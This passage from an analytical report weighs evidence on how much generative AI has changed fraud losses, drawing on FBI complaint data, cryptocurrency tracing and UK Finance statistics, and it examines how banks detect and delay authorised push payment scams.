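Anthropic's 2025 cases include a service that used AI to supply synthetic identities. Scam compounds routinely use face-swapping software in short video calls so that the person on screen matches the profile photos. This is enough to reassure a victim, but a bank that runs liveness detection is harder to fool.

AI changes laundering, the last stage of fraud, least. According to Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a firm that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, scammers increasingly pay Chinese-language networks to launder their takings. The networks find customers through online marketplaces that hold the buyer's payment until the work is done. After the US cut one of the largest marketplaces off from the American financial system, its sellers moved to other platforms with little interruption. Laundering depends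 on contacts, accounts and trust, and Burns Koven describes no role for AI in the laundering itself.

Burns Koven's payment data also suggest that these scams still depend on people. Since about 2022, the money going into scams that combine a fake relationship with a fake investment has dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, after adjustment for trends and seasons. If software ran these scams from end to end, a public holiday would affect them much less. The data don't show whether the people taking the week off chat with victims or move the money.

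### How much of the loss involves AI?

Few official statistics record whether a criminal used AI. The main exception is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts the complaints that Americans send to the bureau's internet crime centre. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2 per cent) came under the heading "AI Related", and these accounted for 4.3 per cent of reported losses. The last two columns of the table show the FBI's reported losses divided by its complaint counts.

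| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Tech support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
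| Employment | $363m | $13m | 3.5% | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% | $40,000 | $20,000 |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint is about twice the average in the rest, but this is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams, which cost victims far more than most frauds, make up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints and 7 per cent of all complaints. When each type of fraud is compared separately, AI-related losses are higher on average for investment, email and employment fraud, and lower for tech support and romance scams. The email figure is based on only 135 complaints.

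The FBI's definition is also loose, because it counts any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence as AI-related. A victim who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading could be in the count even if the criminals used no AI. A victim who spent months chatting with a language model and never suspected it would be missing. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the total of more than $8 billion for investment scams shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap would be the same if most of those scams had not used AI. The insiders' daily use of ChatGPT is better evidence for the FBI's view.

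Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much AI added to losses. If a gang uses a chatbot to polish messages that would have worked anyway, the whole loss counts as AI-related even though AI caused none of it. Losses from frauds that used AI may well be much higher than the FBI's figure, while the losses that AI caused could be lower.

Estimates built on the FBI's count share its problems. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025. Its estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is about 7.1 times the losses reported to the FBI, and multiplying the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses by the same 7.1 gives $6.3 billion. This adjusts for victims who don't report, assuming they would be as likely to mention AI as those who do,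 but it doesn't measure AI's role independently.

### Scams that buy AI tools

Public cryptocurrency ledgers offer a different test because they show what some criminals bought. Burns Koven compared scams that had paid known Chinese sellers of AI tools with scams that had no visible payments to such sellers. Scams that had paid took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for the others. They also received about 35 payments a day versus about four, and their median daily revenue was $4,838 versus $518.

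Burns Koven concludes that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The first conclusion fits the figures better. Daily revenue and the number of payments are both about nine times higher, which suggests more payments of roughly the same size, although one figure is a median and the other an average.

Neither conclusion follows if large, well-run gangs buy more of everything, and the rest of Burns Koven's data suggest that they do. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A batch of accounts can't plausibly multiply a gang's income by 238, so the accounts are a sign of a big operation, and payments to AI sellers may be too. On the other hand, many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, so the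 comparison group includes some operations that use AI, which narrows the measured gap.

A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they bought AI tools, alongside similar gangs that did not.

### Counts of deepfake attempts

The most dramatic growth figures count attempts. Barr said that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years, citing a press release from Signicat, which sells identity checks. The release's headline gives a 2,137 per cent increase in fraud attempts that used deepfakes. A vendor's count rises when criminals try more often, but also when the vendor gains customers or gets better at recognising fakes. It doesn't measure how many attempts succeeded or how much money anyone lost.

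Some evidence that writers cite for AI fraud isn't specific to AI. Jagtiani and colleagues quote a survey in which 79 per cent of institutions experienced payments fraud in 2024. That figure includes failed attempts and doesn't separate out frauds that used AI. They also report that the share of organisations recovering at least three quarters of their stolen money fell from 41 per cent in 2023 to 22 per cent in 2024. They attribute this to the speed of AI-driven attacks, but faster payment systems, which they also mention, could have caused the same fall.

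### Attempts, success and profit

AI has almost certainly increased the number of fraud attempts, though nobody has a reliable count of how many more there are. In the phishing experiment AI matched human experts, so it should raise the success rate of unskilled criminals, or those who don't speak the victim's language, far more than that of skilled ones. No field data show how often AI-assisted scams end in a payment.

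Profit per attempt is harder still to estimate, because it also depends on the stages that AI has not made cheaper. Suppose a scam takes $10,000 from one target in every 1,000, each target costs $4 in staff time, and launderers keep a tenth of the takings. An average attempt brings in $9 after laundering and costs $4, so the profit is $5. If AI cuts the staff cost to $1, the profit rises to $8. The gang could then break even with one victim in 9,000 targets instead of one in 2,250.

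Whether the gang takes money from more people depends on the launderers. If they can handle only 50 payments a month, the gang still has 50 victims. Its monthly profit rises from $250,000 to $400,000, but the public loses no more than before.

The shortage of money mules limits stolen bank transfers in this way. The limit should be looser for cryptocurrency, because the bank can't later pull the victim's payment back from a mule's account. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI. If the supply of mules limits fraud, cheap AI should add victims fastest where people pay in cryptocurrency, and should mostly add to the gangs' profits where the money has to pass through bank accounts.

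## What do bank fraud losses show since generative AI arrived?

Generative AI became available to almost anyone when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If it helped criminals more than banks, bank fraud losses should have risen since then. Britain has good data for checking this, because UK Finance publishes losses and case numbers by type of fraud, going back to 2016 for cards and 2020 for authorised payments. Its members report only cases in which somebody lost money. They count each card or account separately, so fraud on two of one person's cards is recorded as two cases.

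| Year | Unauthorised losses | Unauthorised cases | Authorised (APP) losses | Authorised (APP) cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | 2.91m | £420.7m | 155,000 |
| 2021 | £730.4m | 2.91m | £583.2m | 196,000 |
| 2022 | £726.9m | 2.78m | £485.2m | 207,000 |
| 2023 | £708.7m | 2.73m | £459.7m | 232,000 |
| 2024 | £744.2m | 3.44m | £484.0m | 231,000 |
| 2025 | £703.4m | 3.81m | £576.4m | 248,000 |

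Between 2022 and 2025, total losses rose by 6 per cent, from £1.21 billion to £1.28 billion. Consumer prices rose by more than a tenth, so losses fell slightly in real terms. The number of cases rose by 36 per cent. Unauthorised losses fell a little. APP losses rose by 19 per cent but stayed just below their level in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

The decline in total losses is hard to reconcile with forecasts that cheap AI attacks would overwhelm banks. Losses might have fallen much further without AI, so the decline doesn't show that AI had no effect. The totals also combine losses from card fraud and scams, which moved in opposite directions.

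### Card fraud: more thefts, smaller sums

Cards account for 99 per cent of unauthorised cases. The average theft is the losses divided by the number of cases, and the share prevented is the fraud that banks stopped divided by all the fraud that criminals attempted.

| Year | Card fraud cases | Losses | Loss per case | Share of attempted value prevented | Fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
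| 2016 | 1.82m | £618m | £339 | 61% | 8.4p |
| 2022 | 2.73m | £556m | £204 | 64% | 6.0p |
| 2023 | 2.69m | £551m | £205 | 65% | 5.8p |
| 2024 | 3.41m | £593m | £174 | 67% | 6.0p |
| 2025 | 3.78m | £595m | £158 | 69% | 5.7p |

UK Finance gives the ratio of fraud to card spending without a unit, as 0.084 for 2016 and 0.057 for 2025. It must be a percentage. If 0.057 were a plain fraction, UK card spending in 2025 would have been only about £10 billion, or £150 a person. As a percentage, it implies about £1.04 trillion, or £15,000 a person. The ratios for 2017 to 2019 look wrong, because combined with the reported losses they imply that card spending rose by 41 per cent in 2018 and fell by 23 per cent in 2019. The figures would fit if UK Finance had entered the early ratios one year late. The 2016 ratio would then be 0.083, and the long-run fall would be almost the same.

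Over the nine years, the number of cases doubled, the average theft more than halved, and total losses ended 4 per cent lower. Losses fell relative to card spending mainly because people spent much more by card while criminals took about the same amount.

Most of this improvement came before generative AI. By 2022 the average theft had fallen from £339 to £204, and fraud per £100 had fallen from 8.4p to 6.0p. The value of attempted card fraud, which includes both what criminals took and what banks stopped, fell from £1.60 billion in 2016 to £1.53 billion in 2022, then rose by 26 per cent to £1.93 billion in 2025. Losses rose by only 7 per cent between 2022 and 2025 because banks stopped a growing share. If banks had stopped the same share in 2025 as in 2022, criminals would have taken about £701 million that year, £106 million more than they did.

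Attacks grew sharply, and banks stopped a larger share of them. This is the best support in the British figures for the idea that defenders can keep up with attackers if they continue to invest. But UK Finance doesn't publish what its members spend on fraud controls, so nobody can tell from these figures whether bigger budgets, better software or a change in criminals' habits caused the improvement.

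The average theft may have shrunk because banks are noticing stolen cards sooner, after one purchase instead of five, which would mean the defenders are winning. Or criminals may be keeping each purchase small to avoid setting off alarms, and stealing from more cards to make up the difference. Automation would make that second approach more attractive, because a £130 theft is worth the trouble only if it takes little work. If the second explanation is right, criminals have adapted and fraud affects about a million more cards a year than in 2022, even though banks refund almost all the victims.

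Losses from unauthorised transfers through online, mobile and telephone banking fell from £163 million in 2022 to £104 million in 2025, the lowest total since 2014. Online banking accounts for most of the fall, partly because customers have moved to mobile apps. After rising every year since 2016, mobile losses fell by 10 per cent in 2025, even though the number of cases reached a record.

Some banks identify telephone customers by their voices, which criminals can now imitate with AI. Telephone banking losses nonetheless halved in 2025, to £7.9 million. UK Finance considers voice recognition software an effective defence, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone. Criminals may be getting past some of these systems with cloned voices, but not often enough to raise total telephone banking losses.

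### Redirected payments and false payees

The two categories of APP fraud, malicious redirection (diverted payments) and malicious payee fraud (payments for things that don't exist), have moved apart.

| Year | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220m | £201m |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m |
| 2022 | £241m | £245m |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m |
| 2024 | £160m | £324m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m |

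Redirection losses have fallen by 42 per cent since 2022, while payee losses have risen by 79 per cent. Payee losses rose by 35 per cent in 2025 alone. Investment scams added £63 million, advance fee scams (where the victim pays a charge or deposit to get something larger) £23 million, purchase scams £19 million and romance scams £7 million.

Losses to criminals who posed as the police, a bank or another organisation fell by 48 per cent between 2022 and 2025. They fell even though deepfakes and cloned voices ought to help most with redirection, where the criminal has to pass for a particular person or organisation. British losses to CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a company's boss to order an urgent payment, fell from £13.4 million in 2022 to £5.6 million in 2025. UK Finance counted only 197 cases of CEO fraud in 2025, so one loss the size of the US$25 million that Arup lost this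 way in Hong Kong would have more than tripled the year's total losses. With so few cases, the fall shows that very large deepfake thefts are rare in Britain, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous each attempt is.

UK Finance credits the fall in redirection to continued investment in prevention and to customer education. But payee scams rose at the same banks under the same fraud budgets, so total spending can't explain the difference, although how the banks divided the money might. We would expect this pattern if the outcome depended on whether a working control exists for each type of fraud.

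There were 40 per cent more payee scam cases in 2025 than in 2022, and the average loss rose from about £1,550 to £1,980. Over the same period, investment scam cases rose by 48 per cent and the average loss rose from £11,300 to £14,900. The number of cases should rise if AI mainly lets gangs handle more victims at once, and the average loss should rise if it mainly makes them more persuasive. But both would also rise if gangs hired more people and chose richer targets.

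Criminals may instead have moved from one kind of fraud to the other as banks improved. Since 2022, annual losses from redirection and bank account break-ins have fallen by a combined £160 million, while payee losses have risen by £193 million. Those sums are close enough to suggest such a move. In 2022, however, redirection losses fell by 15 per cent and payee losses by 18 per cent, so criminals did not offset lower takings from one with higher takings from the other that year. National totals don't track individual gangs, so they can't show whether criminals switched.

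Individuals' losses to APP fraud rose from £408 million in 2022 to £501 million in 2025, while losses at firms and other organisations barely changed, from £77 million to £76 million. Companies can require a second person to approve a payment, which few individuals do, but the figures don't show how many companies require this.

### The first half of 2026

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance's latest half-year results. APP losses rose by 22 per cent from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent to £343.5 million. These changes suggest that the 2025 pattern is continuing, but a comparison with the previous half-year suggests otherwise.

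*Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* (2025), from the trade news site PYMNTS, has the results for the first half of 2025. Subtracting them from the full-year figures gives the second-half results.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP losses | £258m | £319m | £316m |
| APP cases | 111,000 | 137,000 | 138,000 |
| Investment scam losses | £98m | £124m | £126m |
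| Unauthorised cases | 1.98m | 1.83m | 1.64m |

APP fraud jumped in the middle of 2025 and then stayed level. The 22 per cent rise compares the new level with the last half-year before the jump. Scams may have reached a plateau, but two half-years is a short period, and a seasonal pattern or late reports could also explain the numbers. Steady improvement in AI tools would more likely cause a steady rise than a single jump, though a new type of scam that spread quickly might cause a jump.

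Unauthorised fraud also reversed its long shift towards many small thefts. Cases fell by 17 per cent while losses hardly moved, so the average loss rose from roughly £177 to £209. Banks prevented £810.5 million, down from £870 million in the first half of 2025 (UK Finance, 2025), which was about 70p of every £1 attempted in both periods. Criminals seem to have made fewer attempts and succeeded at about the same rate.

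Another British count rose instead. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members of the fraud prevention body Cifas filed more than 220,000 cases with its National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, a record for a first half. Identity fraud and account takeover drove the increase. Cifas and UK Finance draw on different members and count different things, so both could be right. For example, if a lender catches an application in a false name, there is no loss for UK Finance to count. A rise in the Cifas count could come from more attempts, more lenders filing reports or better detection.

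### Revisions, delays and missing columns

The 2024 figures seemed to make a stronger case for defender investment than the 2025 figures did. UK Finance (2025) reported that authorised push payment (APP) losses fell by 2 per cent in 2024, to £450.7 million, and that cases fell by 20 per cent, to under 186,000. It attributed the drop in cases partly to investment in technology that flags suspicious payments, an explanation that the consumer group Which? repeated in *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025).

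UK Finance has since revised those numbers. Its 2026 report puts APP losses for 2024 at £484.0 million, up 5 per cent on 2023, and cases at 231,474, almost unchanged. The revised figures therefore no longer show the improvement that had been attributed to better technology. The revision also raised the number of investment scams in 2024 from 7,767 to 11,809.

| 2024 figure | As first published | As revised |
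|---|---|---|
| APP losses | £450.7m | £484.0m |
| APP cases | under 186,000 | 231,474 |
| Investment scam cases | 7,767 | 11,809 |
| Purchase scam cases | 131,447 | 166,798 |
| Unauthorised losses | £722m | £744.2m |

UK Finance says only that it may restate figures after corrections or when more information arrives. The reason for the revision affects how to read the 2025 rise. If the extra cases were late reports, the fairest comparison is between the first figures published for each year, which show APP losses rising by 28 per cent in 2025. If some firms had left out cases and later added them, the published rise of 19 per cent is the better guide. APP fraud grew either way, and a further revision of the same size would take the 2025 total to about £619 million, well above the 2021 record.

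Revisions can also reduce a total. UK Finance first put unauthorised losses for the first half of 2025 at £372 million, but the 2 per cent fall reported a year later implies that it had revised that figure down to about £350 million.

Even accurate loss totals may not show when the scams took place. A bank records a loss when it confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what happened. Some of the 2025 losses must come from scams that began in 2023 or earlier, when criminals had weaker AI tools. UK Finance says the delay doesn't fully explain the rapid rise. The delay still makes it hard to match changes in losses to the release of particular models.

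The "prevented" figure is less reliable than the loss figures. Members supply it, and UK Finance doesn't explain how they calculate it. If a thief tries a stolen card for a £200 purchase in ten shops and the bank blocks every attempt, the bank could count £200 or £2,000. The larger figure would make its defences look better even though the bank had blocked the same attempts.

The prevented-fraud figure can also swing for reasons that have little to do with defence. Cheques accounted for nearly a third of its £171 million increase in 2025, although criminals succeeded with only 795 cheques all year. The value of cheque fraud that banks say they stopped fell from £551 million in 2019 to £12 million in 2023, then rose to £107 million in 2025. A few forged cheques for huge sums could cause these swings. This is a reason to trust the card figures more, since they cover millions of cases and change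 smoothly, but they still depend on the banks' own counting rules.

UK Finance publishes no figure for prevented scams. The closest substitute is a count of scam attempts by BioCatch, which sells software that looks for unusual customer behaviour. In a foreword to UK Finance's 2026 report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025. APP cases nationally rose by 7 per cent. Together, these figures would mean that the share of scam attempts that succeeded fell by about a third, so banks may be getting better at stopping scams even as losses grow. But BioCatch's count would also rise if its software became better at recognising scams, and the nine institutions may not represent the country.

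Authorised and unauthorised fraud are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) describes a scam that begins with a text offering to refund a suspicious purchase. The victim follows a link and approves what looks like an incoming refund but is really a payment to the criminal. Banks told Delesalle and Davey that they struggled to classify such cases. If banks began to label more of them as authorised, recorded APP fraud would rise and recorded unauthorised fraud would fall with no change in crime. Relabelling can't explain the whole split, because APP losses rose by £92 million in 2025 while unauthorised losses fell by only £41 million.

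UK Finance also now knows less about how scams begin. Banks couldn't establish the origin of 24 per cent of APP losses in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022. Criminals use AI mostly at the start of a scam, when they find and approach victims.

### Looking for AI in the figures

UK Finance's tables do not record whether a criminal used AI. The discussion of AI in its 2026 report comes from the foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell defences against AI-enabled fraud. In the accompanying press release, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch said that banks were winning against traditional fraud, while Kamlesh Harry of Nasdaq Verafin attributed the surge in authorised fraud partly to "the technological advantage fraudsters currently enjoy". Both explanations may be correct, but an account that credits defenders whenever losses fall and criminals' technology whenever losses rise would fit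 any result.

Which? (2026) also blamed AI, citing the sharp rise in APP payments sent abroad or between accounts at the same bank as a sign of more sophisticated scams. Losses on payments abroad rose by £20 million in 2025, to £69.6 million, but losses on payments within the same bank rose by only £2.5 million. The destination of a payment is poor evidence of how the criminal persuaded the victim to send it. Money sent abroad is harder for a British bank to recover and, as Which? points out, falls outside the reimbursement rules, so criminals had reasons to prefer it whether or not they used AI.

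Banks gave Delesalle and Davey more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. Some noticed AI more often in late 2025, in deepfakes used to open accounts and in fake celebrity endorsements of investments. They described the scams as more sophisticated versions of familiar ones, and most linked the rise in fraud to the growth in payments.

### Losses per payment

Fraud can grow because people make more payments, even if each payment is no more likely to be fraudulent. Delesalle and Davey calculated fraud rates for Open Banking, a British system that lets an app or website start a payment directly from a customer's bank account with their permission. In 2025 about one Open Banking payment in 6,000 was fraudulent, compared with one in 2,500 for comparable payments across the industry. But Open Banking lost more to fraud per £100 paid, 3.5p compared with 2.6p for the industry payments, probably because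 people use it for larger transfers. The industry rates are likely too low, because some payment firms don't report their fraud to UK Finance.

In the quarterly Open Banking figures, the trend depends on the starting point. In the second quarter of 2024, 0.023 per cent of payments were fraudulent. The rate fell to 0.012 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.024 per cent a year later. It therefore doubled over the last twelve months but barely changed from the second quarter of 2024. The fraud rate by value is more worrying, since the last three quarters were the three highest on record, but the average fraudulent payment fell by £275 in the latest quarter, to £676.

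These rates fit the gradual growth that banks described better than a sudden breakdown of defences. They combine all the banks, so they can't show whether those that invested more did better. The *APP scams performance report* (2026), from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, covers APP fraud sent and received, but its data stop at 7 October 2024, when the reimbursement rules changed. The regulator has since published only quarterly aggregates.

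### Britain and the United States

American losses have grown much faster than British ones. The FBI's yearly total for internet crime roughly doubled, from about $10 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while British payment fraud rose by 6 per cent. The two totals measure different things, however. The FBI counts what victims say they lost, including money sent in cryptocurrency, so its total rises when more people complain. The British total, from UK Finance, consists of losses that banks have confirmed, about half of them from unauthorised card fraud.

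Comparing similar scams is more useful. The table shows each country's 2025 losses per person, based on populations of about 69 million for Britain and 342 million for the United States and an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Type of fraud | Britain, per person | United States, per person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $4.25 | $25.30 | 6 |
| Invoice and CEO fraud (Britain); business email compromise (US) | $0.90 | $8.90 | 10 |
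| Romance scams | $0.75 | $2.70 | 4 |

Some of the gap comes from definitions. UK Finance's APP cases may leave out a British victim who moves savings into a cryptocurrency account in their own name and loses them from there. American companies may also make more large payments by wire. But the American figures are too low because the FBI misses victims who don't complain, and a tenfold difference in business fraud is large for definitions alone to explain.

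The American figures show that fraud has not stayed under control everywhere since 2022. They don't show whether investment decides the outcome, because American banks might have invested less in stopping these scams, and neither the FBI nor UK Finance records what banks spend. The gap between the two countries is widest in business payment fraud, where British losses have fallen as banks introduced warnings and name checks. Different controls could explain that gap as well as different budgets could.

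Worldwide estimates are even harder to use. Nasdaq Verafin puts consumer fraud losses worldwide at £430 billion in 2025 and their growth since 2023 at 9.2 per cent a year. British payment fraud grew by about 4.7 per cent a year over the same period. The worldwide figure is about £52 per person, nearly three times what British banks recorded per person, although Britain is richer than most of the world. The estimate must therefore include much fraud that no bank counts, so its faster growth is weak evidence that British banks defend their customers better than banks elsewhere.

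## Why do persuasion scams grow where banks spend heavily?

British losses to malicious payee scams have grown since 2022, even though banks now stop a larger share of card fraud. A bank has much less evidence of fraud when the customer makes the payment willingly.

### What a bank can see

Suppose a customer opens a banking app to send £2,000 to a new payee. The bank first checks who is using the app by looking at the phone, the passcode or fingerprint, and sometimes the way the person types. Many thieves fail these checks, but a scam victim passes because they are the real customer using their own phone.

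The customer then enters the payee's name, account details and the amount. The bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account and shows the customer the result. It also scores the payment for risk. Jagtiani and colleagues list typical signals: how much the customer has been paying out, whether the payee is new or in a risky country, and how the amount compares with past payments. A high score may lead to a warning, a question about the purpose of the payment or a phone call. Otherwise the money goes through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers, and reaches an account whose history the receiving bank can examine.

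Neither bank sees the fake advert or the months of affectionate messages. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, drew on data and interviews from banks and other payment firms. Some of these firms pointed out that authorised push payments carry less data than card payments, and that the customer may appear to be acting normally.

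The size of a payment can also reveal a scam, but many persuasion scams involve small sums. The table shows the average loss per payment in 2025, calculated from UK Finance figures.

| Type of scam | Payments per case | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate | 1.6 | £11,100 |
| Police or bank impersonation | 3.2 | £2,900 |
| Investment | 3.8 | £3,900 |
| Romance | 9.7 | £640 |
| Purchase | 1.5 | £450 |

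An £11,000 transfer stands out on most personal accounts, but less so on the account of a business that pays large invoices every week. A fraudulent £450 payment for a phone looks like thousands of honest ones. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention for small, single payments was "almost non-existent".

### Facts that a bank can check

Confirmation of payee works against malicious redirection because the receiving bank knows who owns the account. Britain's largest banks began introducing the service in about 2020, and it now covers around 99 per cent of Faster Payments transactions.

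Its early record was mixed. The regulatory news service Vixio reported that APP scams rose by 71 per cent in the first half of 2021, to £355 million, although the largest banks already ran the check. UK Finance's breakdown suggests a reason. Losses to invoice scams, where the victim intends to pay a particular company, fell by 18 per cent in 2021, while losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank rose by 51 per cent. A caller who claims to be rescuing the customer's savings can explain away a name that doesn't match, for example by saying that the "safe account" is in a colleague's name.

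One bank later added a notice to its app that shows customers whether it is really calling them, and wrote new rules for spotting payments linked to bank impersonation scams. The bank told Frontier Economics that reports of these scams had fallen by more than 70 per cent since 2024. Its changes can't account for the whole drop, because police and bank impersonation cases fell by 43 per cent nationally between 2023 and 2025.

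Each of these controls checks a single fact, such as whose account this is or whether the bank is calling. The number of such facts is limited, so banks can come close to covering them all. But nobody can list all the reasons a person might have for paying, and no bank's records show whether a woman on a dating site loves the customer. Banks can partly check a few reasons. For example, they now use a list of registered investment firms, which UK Finance says is helping to reduce investment scams, though it gives no figure. But most payments to firms that aren't on the list are also legitimate.

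Warnings also work less well against investment scams. A house buyer warned about a fake solicitor can ring the real one on a number they already have, but an investor has no quick way to check a fund they have come to trust. Firms told Frontier Economics that a conversation with trained staff often works best, but some cases take several calls, which can last hours, and some customers still insist on paying.

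Bank branches give a rough idea of how much fraud staff can stop by talking to customers. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. UK Finance credits the scheme with stopping £58.8 million in 2025, while victims lost £35.8 million to APP scams through branches. If the two figures cover similar payments, staff stopped about 60 per cent of the money at risk. But victims made only 1 per cent of scam payments in branches and 79 per cent through mobile banking.

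### Why most alerts are wrong

Scam payments are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags honest ones. If 1,000 of 10 million payments are scams, a detector that catches 80 per cent of them flags 800. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest payments, it raises about 50,000 false alarms. Only about 1.6 per cent of its alerts are then correct.

The assumed fraud rate is realistic. Frontier Economics found 90 scam payments per million Faster Payments in the year after October 2024, down from 122 per million in 2023. Delesalle and Davey give a higher industry rate of one payment in 2,500, or 400 per million, but even then only 6 per cent of the alerts would be right.

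| Detector | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 800 | 50,000 | 1.6% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 800 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.008% | 800 | 800 | 50% |

Catching more fraud barely changes the share of alerts that are correct, so a better model helps staff most by flagging fewer honest payments.

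False alarms cost money because staff have to review them. Jagtiani and colleagues assume that a bank takes 15 minutes to review an alert, so 50,800 alerts need 12,700 hours of work. Frontier Economics puts the average scam payment at about £749, which makes the 800 frauds worth about £600,000, or £47 for each hour of staff time. If half the victims insist on paying anyway, the return falls to £24 an hour. It would be higher if stopping one payment also prevented later ones. The 10 million payments in this example are less than one day's traffic on Faster Payments, based on Frontier Economics' figures.

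Jagtiani and colleagues expect an AI assistant that groups and summarises alerts to halve the number staff must review and cut the time for each to nine minutes. That would reduce the 12,700 hours to about 3,800, but their figures are for a hypothetical bank.

Firms that pay for more reviewing report stopping more fraud, though both examples below are self-reported. At one firm, the number of alerts per week tripled and the value of fraud prevented nearly tripled. A large bank spent £3.6 million on extra and more senior staff, which raised its capacity to deal with APP fraud by 42 per cent. It also bought new detection technology. By 2025 it was detecting 53 per cent of attempted scam losses, up from about 37 per cent in 2021. These results are closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defence than to their example of software flaws, because extra effort stops more attacks without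 bringing the bank near complete coverage.

### Signals from outside the payment

Extra information can help a bank separate the 800 frauds from the 50,000 honest payments. Behavioural monitoring checks how a customer uses the app for signs that something is wrong even though the login is genuine. At one bank that buys risk scores and behavioural analytics from outside firms, the value of detected fraud rose by 55 per cent in the month one supplier upgraded its model. A few large cases could cause such a rise in a single month, but the bank's monthly average was also 62 per cent higher than in the previous financial year. However, behavioural monitoring works only when the victim behaves oddly, and a seller of fraud technology admitted to Frontier Economics that some victims don't.

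Phone networks can also give banks clues, and in a British scheme called Scams Signal, mobile networks send banks information in real time. UK Finance cites the scheme as a success but does not say how many scams it stops. Suppose the network could tell the bank that a customer was on a call while making a payment. About 17 per cent of APP cases start by phone or text, so assume that 17 per cent of scam payments happen during a call, compared with 1 per cent of honest ones. Among the 50,800 alerts, 136 frauds and 500 honest payments would coincide with a call, so about one in five alerts that coincided with a call would be fraud. The other 664 frauds would look no more suspicious than before. Most of the cases that a phone signal misses begin online.

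### The case for slowing payments down

Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks should worry less about perfect prediction and more about time. Older wire frauds took two or three days. Criminals using deepfakes often finish in under 90 minutes, and some get the money sent within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, so a short payment delay can last longer than the scam.

Under their plan, a suspicious payment would turn yellow or red on the payments dashboard. Staff would have to call the person who requested it, on a number the bank already holds, before releasing the money. The call would add about three minutes. Some large payments that used to clear in a few minutes would take 15 to 20 minutes. Payments above a fixed sum, such as $500,000, would always need a call.

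The plan also treats disagreement between a bank's models as a reason to pause. But models can also agree for the wrong reasons. The property company Zillow's models learned from the same period of rising house prices and overestimated prices together when the market slowed, contributing to losses of $881 million in 2021.

Jagtiani and colleagues admit that checks will annoy some customers, that business units will ask for exceptions, and that fraud departments' costs often rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the first 6 to 12 months. Their evidence from Britain is weak because the 2024 fall in APP losses and cases that they cite disappeared when UK Finance revised its figures.

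A callback to confirm a payment works only if the person who answers knows the truth. Arup's real finance chief could have told the Hong Kong employee that nobody had asked for the money. A romance scam victim who gets the same call will confirm the payment, and a criminal who has already spent months on the victim can wait out a 20-minute delay.

A longer delay gives the bank time to talk to the customer again, or to learn from another victim that the receiving account belongs to a criminal. Since October 2024, British firms have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, as the FCA explained to bank chief executives. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2024) welcomed the power but wanted guidance to limit its effect on legitimate payments.

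Some respondents to the FCA's consultation asked for an exemption for Open Banking payments, where a customer may be waiting to complete a purchase. Frontier Economics reports that the share of customers completing such payments fell by about 10 percentage points after one firm made them use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant. Businesses risk missing payroll or a property purchase if a payment is delayed. The law firm TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation* explains that banks must cover interest and late-payment charges caused by a delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. If a bank held the 50,000 honest payments in the example for 20 minutes each, customers would wait 16,700 hours in total.

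The best result for delays comes from a firm that began to hold risky payments and release them after checks. Its losses were about 50 per cent below its own forecast, but it introduced new models, warnings and checks on incoming money at the same time. Nobody has published how many honest payments British firms hold up, although Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* says firms should record the number and value of the payments they delay.

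Criminals adapt to these controls too. After checks on large payments were tightened, some firms told Frontier Economics that criminals were getting victims to make several smaller ones. The average number of payments per scam reached 2 in July 2025, up from the usual 1.7.

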